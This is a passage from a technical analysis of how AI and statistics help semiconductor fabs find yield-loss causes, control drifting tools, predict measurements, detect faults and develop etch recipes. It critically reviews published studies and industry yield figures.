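But they usually don't suspect a particular tool. A route of 1,250 steps with four tools at each has 5,000 combinations of tool and step. About 125 harmless combinations (2.5% of 5,000) will then have figures that look at least as bad as the real cause's.

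A stricter threshold helps only with strong faults. To keep the risk of any false suspect below 1%, the engineers must ignore every combination with a probability above two in a million. The etching tool would then make the list only if it had processed at least 14 of the 20 bad lots, so the engineers would miss the intermittent fault. With twice as many lots in the same proportions, the number of false suspects falls from 125 to about 8, but the fab has to make another 20 bad lots first.

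Real investigations can be just as lopsided. Berges (2024) described one on an automotive chip with abnormally high yield loss, which had about 2,500 electrical tests but only 197 lots, or 4,714 wafers. Wafers in the same lot share most of their history, so they add much less evidence than separate lots would. Even if none of the tests were related to the loss, checking each one at the 1% significance level would flag about 25 of them.

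yieldWerx's *Commonality Analysis*, a page from a seller of yield software, is frank about this. It warns that the standard techniques can both flag harmless variables and clear real causes, and says engineers use them to narrow the possibilities before running experiments.

More data can't always separate the cause of lost yield from something that coincided with it. If lots from one etching tool nearly always go on to the same furnace, a fault in either machine makes both look bad. Similarly, if a tool returns from maintenance in the same week that a new, contaminated batch of chemicals arrives, the tool will look faulty.

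The IBM study *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts a wafer's defect density from the process steps it has completed so far. A step's score is the change in the prediction when the model adds that step. The model represents each step as a list of numbers based on the names of its tool, recipe and layer. Similar recipes on similar tools get similar numbers, so the model can learn from wafers whose routes differ slightly. This matters in process development, where a fab may have only one wafer for a given set of conditions.

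*Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (Idé and Miyaguchi, 2025) fixes a weakness in that score. The earlier method in effect treats all later steps as blank, and what counts as blank is arbitrary. The new method compares the best result the wafer could still reach before a step with the best it could reach afterwards. A step can only worsen that best result or leave it unchanged, so the scores are never negative and add up to a running total of damage.

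Both studies used the histories of 787 wafers from the Albany NanoTech fab in New York, each of which went through hundreds of steps. Predictions from the simple version of the earlier model had a correlation of 0.61 with the measured defect density, while those from the new method reached 0.87. But Miyaguchi and colleagues also reached 0.87 after adding process features and tuning their model, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the new scores are better.

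It also doesn't show that the scores identify the right step. In the wafers that Idé and Miyaguchi examined, the big jumps in the running total matched unusually long waits at certain tools, and they report a suspicion that one such wait was the main cause of the defects. This is plausible because an exposed surface can react with air while a wafer waits. But wafers also queue when a tool is down for repair, and the repair may have left particles that caused the defects. Neither study reports an experiment to tell these explanations apart.

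### Split-lot trials

The usual experiment is a split-lot trial. Engineers take a lot of 25 wafers, choose 12 at random to go through the suspect tool, send the other 13 through a different one, and keep everything else the same. Because the choice is random, use of the suspect tool is no longer correlated with a particular week, furnace or batch of chemicals. To investigate the Albany defects, the engineers could have made 12 wafers wait at the tool and sent the other 13 straight through.

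A single lot can confirm only a large effect. With 60 dies on a wafer and a yield of 0.45, chance alone gives a wafer's yield a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 2.6 points. A fault that lowers yield by 10 points is clearly detectable, but a 2-point difference reaches three standard errors only with about 370 wafers, or 15 lots.

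Wafers in a new process vary more than this. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, describes "a lot of volatility" in the company's newest process, with some wafers yielding much more than others (Tom's Hardware, *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers*). If such differences add a standard deviation of 10 points, even a fault that lowers yield by 10 points stands out by only about two standard errors in one lot. Measurement errors make faults even harder to detect, and Bohn (1995) cites earlier work showing that engineers who ignore these errors can draw wrong conclusions from fab experiments.

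AI can choose better candidate causes to test and plan the trial so that it uses fewer wafers. But if two suspected causes always occur together in the old records, more analysis of those records can't separate them, and the trial is still needed.

### LLM agents in failure analysis

Failure analysis involves a lot of searching through old cases and writing reports, and published LLM agents mostly do these tasks. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes one built for the German chipmaker Infineon. An engineer asks a question, such as how to proceed after finding a void in a chip's casing, and the agent searches Infineon's internal wiki and its records of past failure-analysis jobs. It can also run a program that detects voids in acoustic images.

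The test had 15 questions with reference answers. An LLM, Mixtral 8x7B, scored each of the agent's answers from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the reference answer. The best configuration averaged 3.6.

That score is probably a little high. It is the best of many configurations tested on only 15 questions, so luck partly determines which one scores highest, as it does when identifying suspect tools. In the winning configuration, Mixtral also both wrote and graded the answers. But Mixtral is far weaker than the models of 2026, and a current one would very likely do better.

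A better model may not solve every problem, though. In early experiments, Dobrovsky and colleagues found that the answers depended more on how clear the question was and whether the agent could retrieve the relevant information than on changes to the agent. Prompts designed to infer likely causes did not consistently help. The study used real company records and ran the agent on Infineon's own cloud, but it included no user trial and didn't test whether the agent could find the cause of an unsolved failure.

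*SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) goes further towards automating the whole report. One agent classifies and describes a defect image, and another proposes causes from equipment alarms and similar past cases. Two more judge severity and suggest recipe changes. The system takes 48 seconds, which Kaushik compares with several hours for an engineer's review and report.

The classifier was right on 129 of 140 held-out images, or 92.1%. A repeat run with the same data gave 90.0%. Most of the images are wafer maps from the public WM-811K benchmark, but a program drew about a third of the images, including all the scratches. In the better run, 5 of the 14 maps that the classifier labelled defect-free had defects, which a fab could then miss.

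The evidence on root causes is much weaker. Kaushik tested five cases, using equipment alarms and records of past cases that he wrote himself. GPT-4o, another LLM, scored the proposed causes on how specific they were, how useful they were as guidance and how well they fit the evidence, but not on whether they were correct. The average score was 3.60 out of 5 with alarms and past cases, and 2.74 with only the image description. It was highest, at 3.73, with alarms alone, though with five cases the difference from 3.60 means little.

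One of the published examples shows why that is a problem. The system attributes a ring of failures to faulty removal of excess resist from the wafer's edge, and cites an alarm from an etching step as part of the evidence. But the ring lies at 60–75% of the wafer's radius, and edge removal normally affects only the outermost few millimetres. The explanation is specific and sounds expert, but an engineer who followed it would probably check the wrong machine.

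*WaferSAGE* (2026) has a similar gap. One of its prompts instructs a model to identify the root cause and the type of equipment from a wafer map. Another is for turning a written analysis of a map into a marking scheme, with keywords that a correct answer must contain. The scheme rewards agreement with the written analysis, which may not name the true cause.

A more convincing test would use past factory cases in which a split-lot trial had confirmed the cause. The agent would get only the data that engineers had at the start, and it would be scored on how often its first few suggestions included the true cause. No such result has been published for any of these three systems.

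### What faster analysis does to a learning cycle

Suppose a learning cycle in the reference factory takes 20 weeks: 16 for the wafers to go through the fab and 4 for testing, analysis and deciding on the next change. If AI does the 4 weeks of work ten times faster, the cycle still takes 16.4 weeks, because the wafers need 16. Saving a few hours on a report, as *SemiFA* promises, would barely shorten a cycle of this length.

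Where they can, engineers avoid the long wait by running short-loop experiments, in which they put wafers through only the steps in question and measure them straight away. If processing and analysis each take 2 weeks, doing the analysis ten times faster cuts the cycle from 4 weeks to 2.2. Fast analysis helps most in these experiments, but they work only for faults that show up before the chip is finished.

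Better analysis can save more time than faster analysis. If engineers' first two suspects are wrong and the third is right, finding the cause takes three full cycles, or 60 weeks. A better shortlist that lets them find it in two cycles saves 20 weeks, while doing the analysis ten times faster in all three cycles saves about 11. Fabs also run many experiments at once, so part of the benefit would come from choosing which experiments to run on the available wafers.

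As with inspection, speed matters when a faulty tool is still running. Suppose one of four tools at a step lowers the yield of its wafers from 0.45 to 0.35. The reference factory then loses about 500 good dies a day, so finding the tool two weeks sooner saves about 7,000 good dies, or 2.6% of a month's output.

Finding such a tool from final yield is slow because the results arrive late. Robinson (2019) notes this lag in *Toward Zero Defect Best Performing Tools*, slides from the inspection-equipment maker KLA, and says that improving yield across a fab takes several quarters.

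### How long recent yield ramps took

The production ramp of Intel's 18A process is unusually well documented publicly for a leading-edge process. Mass production began in October 2025, according to Herald Business' *Intel to mass-produce 1.4-nanometer chips in 2028*. Around then, Zinsner said yields were good enough to supply customers but too low for normal profits. He expected yields to be high enough to meet Intel's cost target by the end of 2026 and to reach the industry standard in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress but still lags behind*. On that schedule, 18A would reach industry-standard yields at least 14 months after mass production began.

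In late 2025 John Pitzer, Intel's head of investor relations, said that yield on a new process improves by an industry average of about 7% a month and that Intel was now improving at that rate, according to HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength*. By May 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was claiming 7–8% a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026).

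Neither statement makes clear whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the existing yield. Seven points a month would take a process from 45% to 100% in eight months, which seems too fast to sustain. Read as a proportion, 7% a month doubles yield in about ten months. The reference chip's yield would rise from 0.45 to 0.67 in about six months, the same gain as halving D0. Even this rate must eventually slow, because two 7% increases would take a yield of 0.90 above 1.

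The research firm BlueFin put the D0 of Intel's 18A process near the lower end of the range from 0.1 to 0.2, according to TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly*, published in August 2026. For a die of 1.1 square centimetres, a D0 of 0.10 means a Poisson yield of 0.90. If yield rose 7% a month, it would have been 0.49 nine months earlier, with a D0 of about 0.65. If both BlueFin's estimate and the 7% rate are right, Intel removed about 85% of the killer defects in nine months.

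That is a big improvement, but TSMC has reached such levels on a similar timescale. Its older 7 nm process had fallen to 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after volume production began, according to AnandTech's "Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm".

TSMC has published comparisons of defect density for its 2 nm process, which entered mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025, but no absolute figures. Two quarters before mass production, the process had a lower defect density than the 3, 5 and 7 nm processes did at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. TSMC has since claimed that defects are falling faster than they did at 3 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026). TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that the company planned to ramp up five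 2 nm fabs in 2026. Those fabs should give it more wafers to learn from.

Intel says defects on 14A, its next process, are falling faster than on any of its processes since 22 nm. Such comparisons between generations need some care. International Business Times' *Intel Says 14A Chip Defect Reduction Is Its Best Progress* (2026) notes that inspection equipment has changed since then, which has also changed how fabs detect and measure defects.

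These figures don't separate the effect of AI from that of better equipment, more wafers or experience with earlier processes. The learning-cycle example gives a rough idea of what faster analysis alone could add. If each cycle took 16.4 weeks instead of 20 and brought the same improvement, the reference chip's yield would rise from 0.45 to 0.67 in about five months rather than six.

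## Keeping equipment on target and catching its faults

A recipe that gives good yield in March can give worse yield in May because the condition of the tools that run it keeps changing. Fabs respond by measuring some wafers, predicting the measurements they skip, adjusting recipes and checking sensor data for signs of tool faults.

### Why tools drift and fabs measure so little

In an etching chamber, an electric field accelerates ions from a plasma (a gas of charged and reactive particles) onto the wafer, where they knock atoms out of the surface. Some of the removed material settles on the chamber walls. Coated walls absorb reactive atoms at a different rate from clean ones, so the gas above the wafer slowly changes even when the flow meter readings stay the same. The ions also erode parts such as the ring around the wafer. This wear distorts the electric field near the wafer's rim and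 can spoil the outermost dies. When technicians clean the walls or replace the ring, the process changes abruptly, and the old recipe settings may no longer suit it.

*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Samsung and two Korean universities, analyses etching data that contains both kinds of change. Some sensor readings rose gradually over time, and the etched dimension shifted towards larger values from month to month.

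Measuring every wafer would reveal such changes quickly, but measuring tools can cost millions of dollars each, so many process tools have to share them. Su, Yu and Ogunnaike write in *Effects of Sampling Rate, Metrology Delay and Process Hold on the Stability* that, as a result, fabs choose wafers to measure ad hoc, queues form at the measuring tools, and the results come back after varying delays.

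### Predicting a measurement from sensor data

Virtual metrology starts from traces, which are recordings of each sensor's readings during a process step. Twenty years ago most tools had dozens of sensors per chamber, and leading ones now have hundreds of sensing channels, according to Bahadur and da Silva of SEMI. A sensor typically takes ten readings a second, so it produces 3,000 readings in a five-minute step.

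Most methods first reduce the traces to features, which are numbers that summarise them. Choi and colleagues use averages and spreads, the time a signal takes to rise or settle, its steepest slope, its main frequencies, how closely groups of sensors move together, and how much the readings change between parts of the step. They keep the features that correlate best with the measured dimension and fit a weighted sum:

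**predicted dimension = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + c**

Each z is a feature, each w is its weight and c is a constant. Ridge regression fits the model by minimising the squared errors on past wafers plus a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a model with many features and few wafers can match the training data largely by chance.

Studies usually score the predictions with R²:

**R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)**

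A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means they are worse.

Han, Lee and Ko (2026), in *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, predicted film thickness for production wafers from Intel. Experts first chose 30 process parameters from more than 1,000. A neural network then turned each parameter's trace in each sub-step into a list of numbers, and an attention mechanism weighted these lists for each film layer. The full model reached an R² of 0.72 on 126 test wafers, compared with 0.71 for a simple neural network.

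An R² of 0.72 means the typical error is about 53% of the normal spread in thickness, which is useful but far too large for the model to replace the measuring tool. The new design's errors are only about 2% smaller than the simple network's, and both scores come from one modest test set, so this is weak evidence for the new design. The model still had over 1,000 inputs (30 parameters in each of 35 sub-steps) and only 558 training wafers.

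Han and colleagues also treat the attention weights as evidence of what controls thickness, and describe a strong causal role for temperature. But the weights show only which readings the model relies on. As with suspect tools, when two readings rise and fall together, the model can rely on one instead of the other without any change in the chamber.

A prediction is much more useful with an estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts 101 nm for a film that must not exceed 103 nm. If its recent errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 nm, the limit is four standard deviations away and the wafer can go to the next step. If they had a standard deviation of 2 nm, there is roughly a 16% chance that the film is too thick, and the fab should measure it. Good uncertainty estimates matter most where data is scarce. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026), which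 develops a method for small production data sets, notes that virtual metrology developed mostly in high-volume, data-rich processes.

### When the model goes out of date

A virtual metrology model is trained on a chamber's past behavior, so its predictions can become less accurate when drift or maintenance changes the process. After a chamber clean, the fab can measure the first few wafers and retrain the model, or keep the model and correct its predictions.

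Choi and colleagues tested the second approach on two sets of wafers in the order in which the fab had processed them. They trained on the first 25%, used the next 15% for tuning and a first test, and kept the last 60% for a blind test. Their method adds two corrections to a fixed ridge model:

**prediction = fixed model + feature correction + offset for the tool and chamber**

The feature correction shifts the weights of features linked to recent errors. The offset combines running averages of recent errors for all wafers, for each tool and for each chamber. The average for a chamber that has processed few wafers gets little weight until more results arrive.

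| Data set | Wafers | Blind-test R², fixed ridge model | Blind-test R², updated after each wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 899 | −0.60 | 0.96 |
| D2 | 5,798 | −0.61 | 0.21 |

There is a strong case against leaving a model unchanged, because in both sets the fixed model ended up worse than guessing the average. But the updated model's R² of 0.96 in the blind test is less impressive than it looks. On earlier test wafers from the same set, its R² was only 0.19, even though its typical error was smaller. The blind-test score was higher because those wafers included a big jump in the etched dimension, which made the overall spread more than five times as large. A model that follows such a jump gets a high R² even if it predicts the smaller differences between wafers badly.

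Removing the offset correction drops the blind-test scores to −0.44 and −0.59, so most of the benefit comes from this correction, which averages recent errors and makes no direct use of the new wafer's sensor readings. The study doesn't compare its method with simply repeating the last measured value, which might also have done well on D1. It also assumes that each wafer's true measurement arrives before the next prediction, although long gaps between measurements are the main reason for wanting predictions in a fab.

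Keeping models running also takes routine work. Jeff David of PDF Solutions told Semiconductor Engineering that different products may need separately trained models, and that input data is missing "more often than we'd like" when a prediction is due.

### Run-to-run control

A run-to-run controller also averages recent errors, but uses the result to change the recipe. The commonest version assumes a simple relationship:

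**Y = βu + a**

Y is the result, such as film thickness, and u is the setting the fab can change, such as deposition time. The process gain β is how much the result changes per unit change in the setting. The offset a is everything else that affects the result, and it changes as the tool drifts. The controller uses an estimated gain, b, and an estimated offset, â.

Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, set out the two steps. EWMA stands for exponentially weighted moving average, because the influence of each old measurement fades by a constant factor. After a run, the controller updates the offset:

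**new â = λ(Y − bu) + (1 − λ) × old â**

Here Y − bu is the offset implied by the newest wafer, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gets. The controller then resets the recipe to hit the target T:

**u = (T − â)/b**

For example, a recipe deposits film at 2 nm per second for 50 seconds to reach a target thickness of 100 nm. After maintenance, the films come out 4 nm too thick. With λ = 0.3 and a correct gain, the controller first estimates the offset as 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 nm and shortens the deposition to 49.4 seconds, which leaves an error of 2.8 nm. After the next wafer, the estimate rises to 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 2.04 nm and the error falls to 1.96 nm. A third correction reduces the error to 1.37 nm.

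Setting λ to 1 would remove the whole error in one step, but it would also chase every random fluctuation. If the tool is stable and its results vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the controlled results have a standard deviation of

**σ√(2/(2 − λ))**

Variation is 41% higher than with no controller when λ is 1, and about 8% higher when λ is 0.3. Engineers choose λ by weighing this extra variation against the faster response.

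The controller also lags behind a steady drift. If the offset grows by δ with every run, the error settles at δ/λ, because at that size each correction cancels the new drift. A drift of 0.15 nm per run with λ = 0.3 gives a permanent error of 0.5 nm. The double EWMA controller also estimates the rate of drift and can remove this lag. *Stability Analysis of Double Ewma Run-To-Run Control with Metrology Delay*, by Good and Qin, describes it as popular for processes with steady drift.

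### Late measurements and a wrong gain

The wafers that run while a measurement is pending get a recipe that is already out of date. With a correct gain and a delay of f runs, the lag grows to

**δ/λ + fδ**

In the example, a delay of ten runs raises the error from 0.5 to 2 nm. After a sudden 4 nm jump, ten more wafers get the full error before the first correction.

In practice the delay varies. In an example from Ai and colleagues, the fab doesn't measure the sixth and eighth runs, and the result of the seventh arrives five runs late, so at the eighth run the controller still uses the result of the fifth. Tools with several chambers add to the delay because they process many wafers at once.

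The controller's estimate of the gain can also be wrong. When there is no delay, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − ξλ, where ξ is the true gain divided by the estimated gain. The table shows how the 4 nm error changes when λ is 0.3.

| True gain ÷ estimated gain | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.40 nm | 2.89 nm | 2.46 nm |
| 1 | 2.80 nm | 1.96 nm | 1.37 nm |
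| 2 | 1.60 nm | 0.64 nm | 0.26 nm |
| 5 | −2.00 nm | 1.00 nm | −0.50 nm |
| 7 | −4.40 nm | 4.84 nm | −5.32 nm |

If the tool responds much more strongly than the controller assumes, each correction overshoots. The errors grow without limit when the ratio of actual to assumed response exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the controller's smoothing weight. Ingolfsson and Sachs (1993), in *Stability and Sensitivity of an EWMA Controller*, established a simple stability condition of this kind, linking λ to the estimated gain.

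Delay makes a wrong gain more likely to cause instability. With one run of delay, the stability limit falls from 2/λ to 1 + 1/λ. For λ = 0.3, it falls from 6.7 to 4.3, so the ratio of 5 in the table would produce growing swings. The limit approaches 2 as the delay gets longer, but any positive ratio below 2 is stable with any fixed delay.

A factor of two is a wide margin for a step such as deposition, where the gain is roughly the growth rate and engineers should know it to within a few percent. Late measurements there usually cause lag rather than instability. Instability is a greater risk for processes that engineers understand less well, or for the double EWMA controller. According to Ai and colleagues, earlier work found that deliberately overestimating the gain can make the double EWMA controller unstable when measurements are late, although it is a safe precaution when they are on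 time.

When a tool runs many products and each has its own controller, a controller's offset gets no updates while the tool runs other products. Ai and colleagues found that on a drifting tool, the first wafers of a product after a long break from running it can end up far from target.

Virtual metrology gives the controller a predicted value for every wafer almost immediately. In the drift example, this would cut the lag from 2 nm back to 0.5 nm. But if the predictions are 1 nm too high after a chamber clean, the controller will make every film 1 nm too thin while the predicted values match the target. A fab therefore still needs real measurements to correct the predictions, especially after maintenance.

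### Results at SK hynix and on an older etching line

SK hynix, the Korean memory maker, has combined the two methods in production since December 2022, starting with thin-film deposition. Its software, Panoptes VM, comes from Gauss Labs, in which SK hynix has invested. SK hynix first reported that the system had cut process variability by 21.5% on average. Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 20* later reported a reduction of about 29% from feeding the predictions into process control.

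The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs* reports that the system has virtually measured over 50 million wafers, at more than one a second, or more than 2.6 million a month. SK hynix finishes far fewer wafers than that, so the total almost certainly counts a wafer each time it returns for another film. The total still shows that the system is well past the pilot stage.

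These figures are more specific than the unquantified reduction in variation that NVIDIA claims for TSMC, but they come from the user and the seller, and they don't translate directly into yield. If the limits on film thickness were two standard deviations either side of the target, 4.6% of films would have fallen outside them before, and cutting the standard deviation by 29% would reduce that to 0.5%. If the limits were three standard deviations away, only 0.27% would have fallen outside them before, so there was almost nothing to gain. The companies report better yield without giving a number. They also don't specify whether "variability" means the standard deviation or the variance, and a 29% cut in variance would be only a 16% cut in standard deviation.

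The software has since spread to lithography. SK hynix (2026) describes GRACE, a system that measures how strongly each input affects the predicted overlay, the alignment of one layer's pattern with the layers beneath it. The company has used GRACE in production since 2025 to detect abnormalities and look for their causes, but reports no results.

An older article in Semiconductor Digest reports that run-to-run control raised Cpk from 2.02 to 3.44 on seven tools that etched transistor gates. Cpk is the distance from the process average to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. The increase corresponds to a 41% smaller spread if the average stayed in the same place.

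The effect on yield was probably tiny, because at a Cpk of 2.02 the limit was already six standard deviations from the mean and almost no wafers would have fallen outside it. More uniform gates can still make chips faster or more consistent. According to the article, control also eliminated 8 hours of cycle time per lot and many test wafers. Eight hours is about 0.3% of the 14 to 20 weeks an advanced wafer now spends in the fab, but each test wafer avoided frees tool time for a wafer the fab can sell.

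### Detecting faults from sensor traces

Run-to-run control can hide a fault by correcting its effect. If a slow leak reduces film growth, the controller lengthens the deposition, say from 50 seconds to 56. The film is still 100 nm thick, but it grew 11% more slowly and may contain gas from the leak. A fault detection system should therefore monitor the recipe corrections as well as the sensors.

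The traditional method is a control chart. Engineers record a sensor's normal average and standard deviation, and the chart raises an alarm when a reading falls more than three standard deviations from the average. According to Semiconductor Digest, control charts detect only a small class of deviations and generally don't reveal the cause.

It also works poorly with hundreds of sensors. A single chart raises a false alarm on 0.27% of normal wafers. If a chamber has 300 independent sensors with one chart each, 56% of normal wafers will trigger at least one alarm. Widening the limits reduces false alarms but misses more real faults, the same trade-off that makes rare defects hard to filter in inspection.

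Multivariate detectors check whether the readings fit together. For example, a valve opens wider when more gas flows in, to keep the pressure constant. Let x and y be the flow and the valve opening, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and let ρ be their correlation. Hotelling's T² statistic measures how unusual the pair is:

**T² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²)/(1 − ρ²)**

With a correlation of 0.95 between flow and valve opening, T² is about 4 when both are two standard deviations high, which is normal. When the flow is two standard deviations high and the valve opening is two standard deviations low, T² is 160, well above the threshold of about 12 that gives the same false-alarm rate as a single chart. Neither reading would trigger an alarm on its own chart, but the combination clearly indicates a fault, perhaps a flow meter that reads too high.

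Deep-learning detectors extend this idea to whole traces. One type, an autoencoder, compresses a trace into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. Engineers train it on normal wafers, so it usually reconstructs normal traces well and unusual ones badly. A large reconstruction error raises an alarm. Training needs no examples of faults, which helps because faults are rare. But a freshly cleaned chamber or a new product can also produce unusual traces, so the fab can get many alarms when its engineers are busy with other changes.

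Another approach is to predict whether the wafer will be defective. *Detecting Defective Wafers Via Modular Networks* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts quality measures such as roughness and resistance from sensor data, using a separate network module for each stage of manufacturing. Existing models often fail to carry over from one product to another. Combining modules to match each product's route through manufacturing is meant to fix this.

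Bahadur and da Silva argue for running detectors on or beside the tool rather than in a distant data centre. They give response times of 15 to 45 milliseconds for local systems and 800 to 2,400 milliseconds for the cloud. The difference matters for stopping an electrical arc during etching, but not for most run-to-run corrections, because the controller has minutes until the next wafer.

### How much an excursion costs

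Fast detection helps mainly by limiting excursions. Suppose a chamber that processes 10 wafers an hour suddenly starts ruining all of them. The fab measures one in every four 25-wafer lots, so it measures a lot from this chamber every 10 hours, and the result takes another 6 hours. On average, the fault runs for 11 hours and ruins 110 wafers. The reference factory would lose 2,970 good dies, or 1.1% of a month's output.

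A sensor alarm after the first bad wafer would save nearly all the wafers that a fault would otherwise ruin. Better prediction alone can't do this if the fault doesn't show up in the sensor data, for example because a particle source sits where no sensor can detect it. The yearly saving also depends on how often such faults occur, which chipmakers have little reason to publish.

### Matching chambers

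If chambers running the same recipe don't match, a wafer's quality depends on which chamber processed it. Ordinary measurements are slow to reveal small differences. If thickness varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 1 nm and two chambers' averages differ by 0.5 nm, it takes 72 measured wafers from each chamber for the difference to reach three standard errors. If one wafer in 25 is measured, each chamber has to process 1,800 wafers, which takes more than a week at 10 an hour.

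Virtual metrology predicts a value for every wafer. If its errors were random with a standard deviation of 1 nm, 144 predictions per chamber would be enough, and the fab would have them in 15 hours. SK hynix says Panoptes VM has revealed differences between tools that were hard to analyse at low sampling rates. This is plausible, but depends on the errors being random. If the model is consistently 0.5 nm too high for one chamber, more predictions only make a false difference look more certain, and engineers need real measurements from both chambers to correct the error.

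Engineers can also compare the chambers' sensor traces directly. *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) warns that differences in the shape of the traces don't relate directly to wafer quality, because the tools contain feedback loops. If a pump weakens, the pressure controller opens the valve further, so the valve traces differ even though the wafers may be identical. If a pressure gauge drifts, the controller holds the wrong pressure while the gauge shows the right one, so chambers with matching pressure traces produce different wafers.

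One model can serve two chambers even if they don't match. *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation and Equipment Matching* (2023) applies domain adaptation to virtual metrology for etching. Domain adaptation aligns data from different machines so that a model trained on one can work on another. This could reduce the measurements needed when a fab adds a new tool, but making the tools produce the same wafers still requires adjusting a recipe or replacing a part.

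### Predictive maintenance

A fab can repair a part after it fails, replace it on a fixed schedule, or use predictive maintenance, which means replacing it when sensor data suggests that failure is near. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025), which covers industry in general, notes that fixed schedules often lead to unnecessary work.

Software that predicts failures usually combines several signals, such as vibration and temperature, into one health indicator and estimates how long the part has left. The hard part is getting examples of failure to learn from. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) notes that companies rarely let equipment run until it fails completely. A fab that replaces every pump early collects a lot of data on healthy pumps and almost none on failing ones, so a better algorithm may not help much.

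An invented example illustrates the possible gain. A pump lasts 100 days on average, with a standard deviation of 15 days. To keep failures rare, the fab replaces it after 70 days, or 5.2 times a year. If software could predict the failure date with a standard deviation of 5 days, the fab could replace the pump 10 days before the predicted date with the same risk of failure. It would then replace the pump after 90 days on average, or 4.1 times a year. If each replacement takes the tool out of use for a day, this saves a little over one day a year, or 0.3% of the tool's time.

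A tool has many parts that wear out, so the savings could add up, but they would be smaller when technicians replace several parts during one stop, as they often do. The gain is larger if parts fail unpredictably or a failure ruins wafers. Bahadur and da Silva call predictive maintenance one of the most mature uses of AI on production equipment. They say its benefits include less unplanned downtime, longer component life and lower costs, but they give no figures.

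### The part of a repair that software can't shorten

When a chamber fails, engineers work out what is wrong. Technicians then open the chamber, replace the part, close it, pump the air out and check for leaks. Next they recondition the chamber by running the process on dummy wafers until the walls have a stable coating. Finally they requalify the tool by processing test wafers and measuring them to show that the tool meets its specifications.

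An agent's advice fits into the first of these stages. In one example, which uses equipment data Kaushik invented, the agent links a scratch to a pressure anomaly that occurred 45 minutes before inspection at the vacuum chuck, the plate that holds the wafer. It recommends replacing the gasket and checking that the chuck is flat to within 2 micrometres. A technician still has to do both, even if the diagnosis is right.

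The effect of faster diagnosis on output depends on how much of the repair time diagnosis takes. Suppose a repair takes 24 hours, 6 of them for diagnosis. An AI system that diagnoses ten times faster would cut the total to 18.6 hours. Suppose also that such repairs account for half of the lost time in the reference factory, where the bottleneck tools work 80% of the month. The faster diagnosis would then raise working time to about 82.3% and output from 10,000 to roughly 10,280 wafers a month. Even instant diagnosis would add only about 30 more.

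Preventing failures also avoids the physical work of repair. If better monitoring prevented a third of these repairs without adding other maintenance, working time would rise to 83.3% and output to about 10,420 wafers, even if diagnosis were no faster. Software might also shorten requalification, for example by choosing the most informative tests, similar to the reduction in test wafers on the older etching line, but pumping and reconditioning the chamber would still take just as long.

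Robots could in principle take over some of the manual work, but the ones Bahadur and da Silva describe are for factory logistics and use local AI to plan short movements and avoid collisions.

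## Developing process recipes from few experiments

Run-to-run control adjusts a recipe that already works, but when a chipmaker introduces a new film, a deeper hole or a new material, engineers first have to find one. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of one experiment at more than $1,000 for the wafer, the tool and the electron microscopy. Engineers therefore typically test only around a hundred of the many trillions of possible recipes.

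Kanarik and coauthors worked at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools. Papers on newer methods still cite their competition between engineers and algorithms as a benchmark.

### Eleven settings and six requirements

Players in the competition had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide, a difficult but common task. They controlled 11 settings: the chamber pressure, two radio-frequency powers, five gas flows, the wafer temperature, and the frequency and length of the power pulses. If each setting could take 15 values, there would be nearly 9 trillion possible recipes.

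A successful recipe had to meet six requirements. The hole had to be 2,250 to 2,750 nm deep, and the etch had to advance at least 100 nm a minute. At least 350 nm of the original 750 nm of photoresist had to remain. The hole had to be 190 to 210 nm wide both at the top and at its widest point, and the widths at the top and bottom could differ by no more than 15 nm.

These requirements conflict. The fluorocarbon gases remove the oxide but also leave a Teflon-like layer that protects the resist and the walls of the hole. Too little of this layer lets the hole bulge and the resist wear away, while too much clogs the hole and stops the etch. Most settings affect this balance, so correcting the width can spoil the depth.

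A hundred trials are too few to map such a process. Even a quadratic model of a single requirement has 78 unknown coefficients: a constant, 11 slopes, 11 curvatures and 55 interactions between pairs of settings. Fitting it would use up most of the trials, and Kanarik and colleagues expect more complicated interactions to matter close to the target.

### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation often uses a Gaussian process as its statistical model. A Gaussian process assumes that similar settings give similar results, and its predictions become less certain further from the settings already tried.

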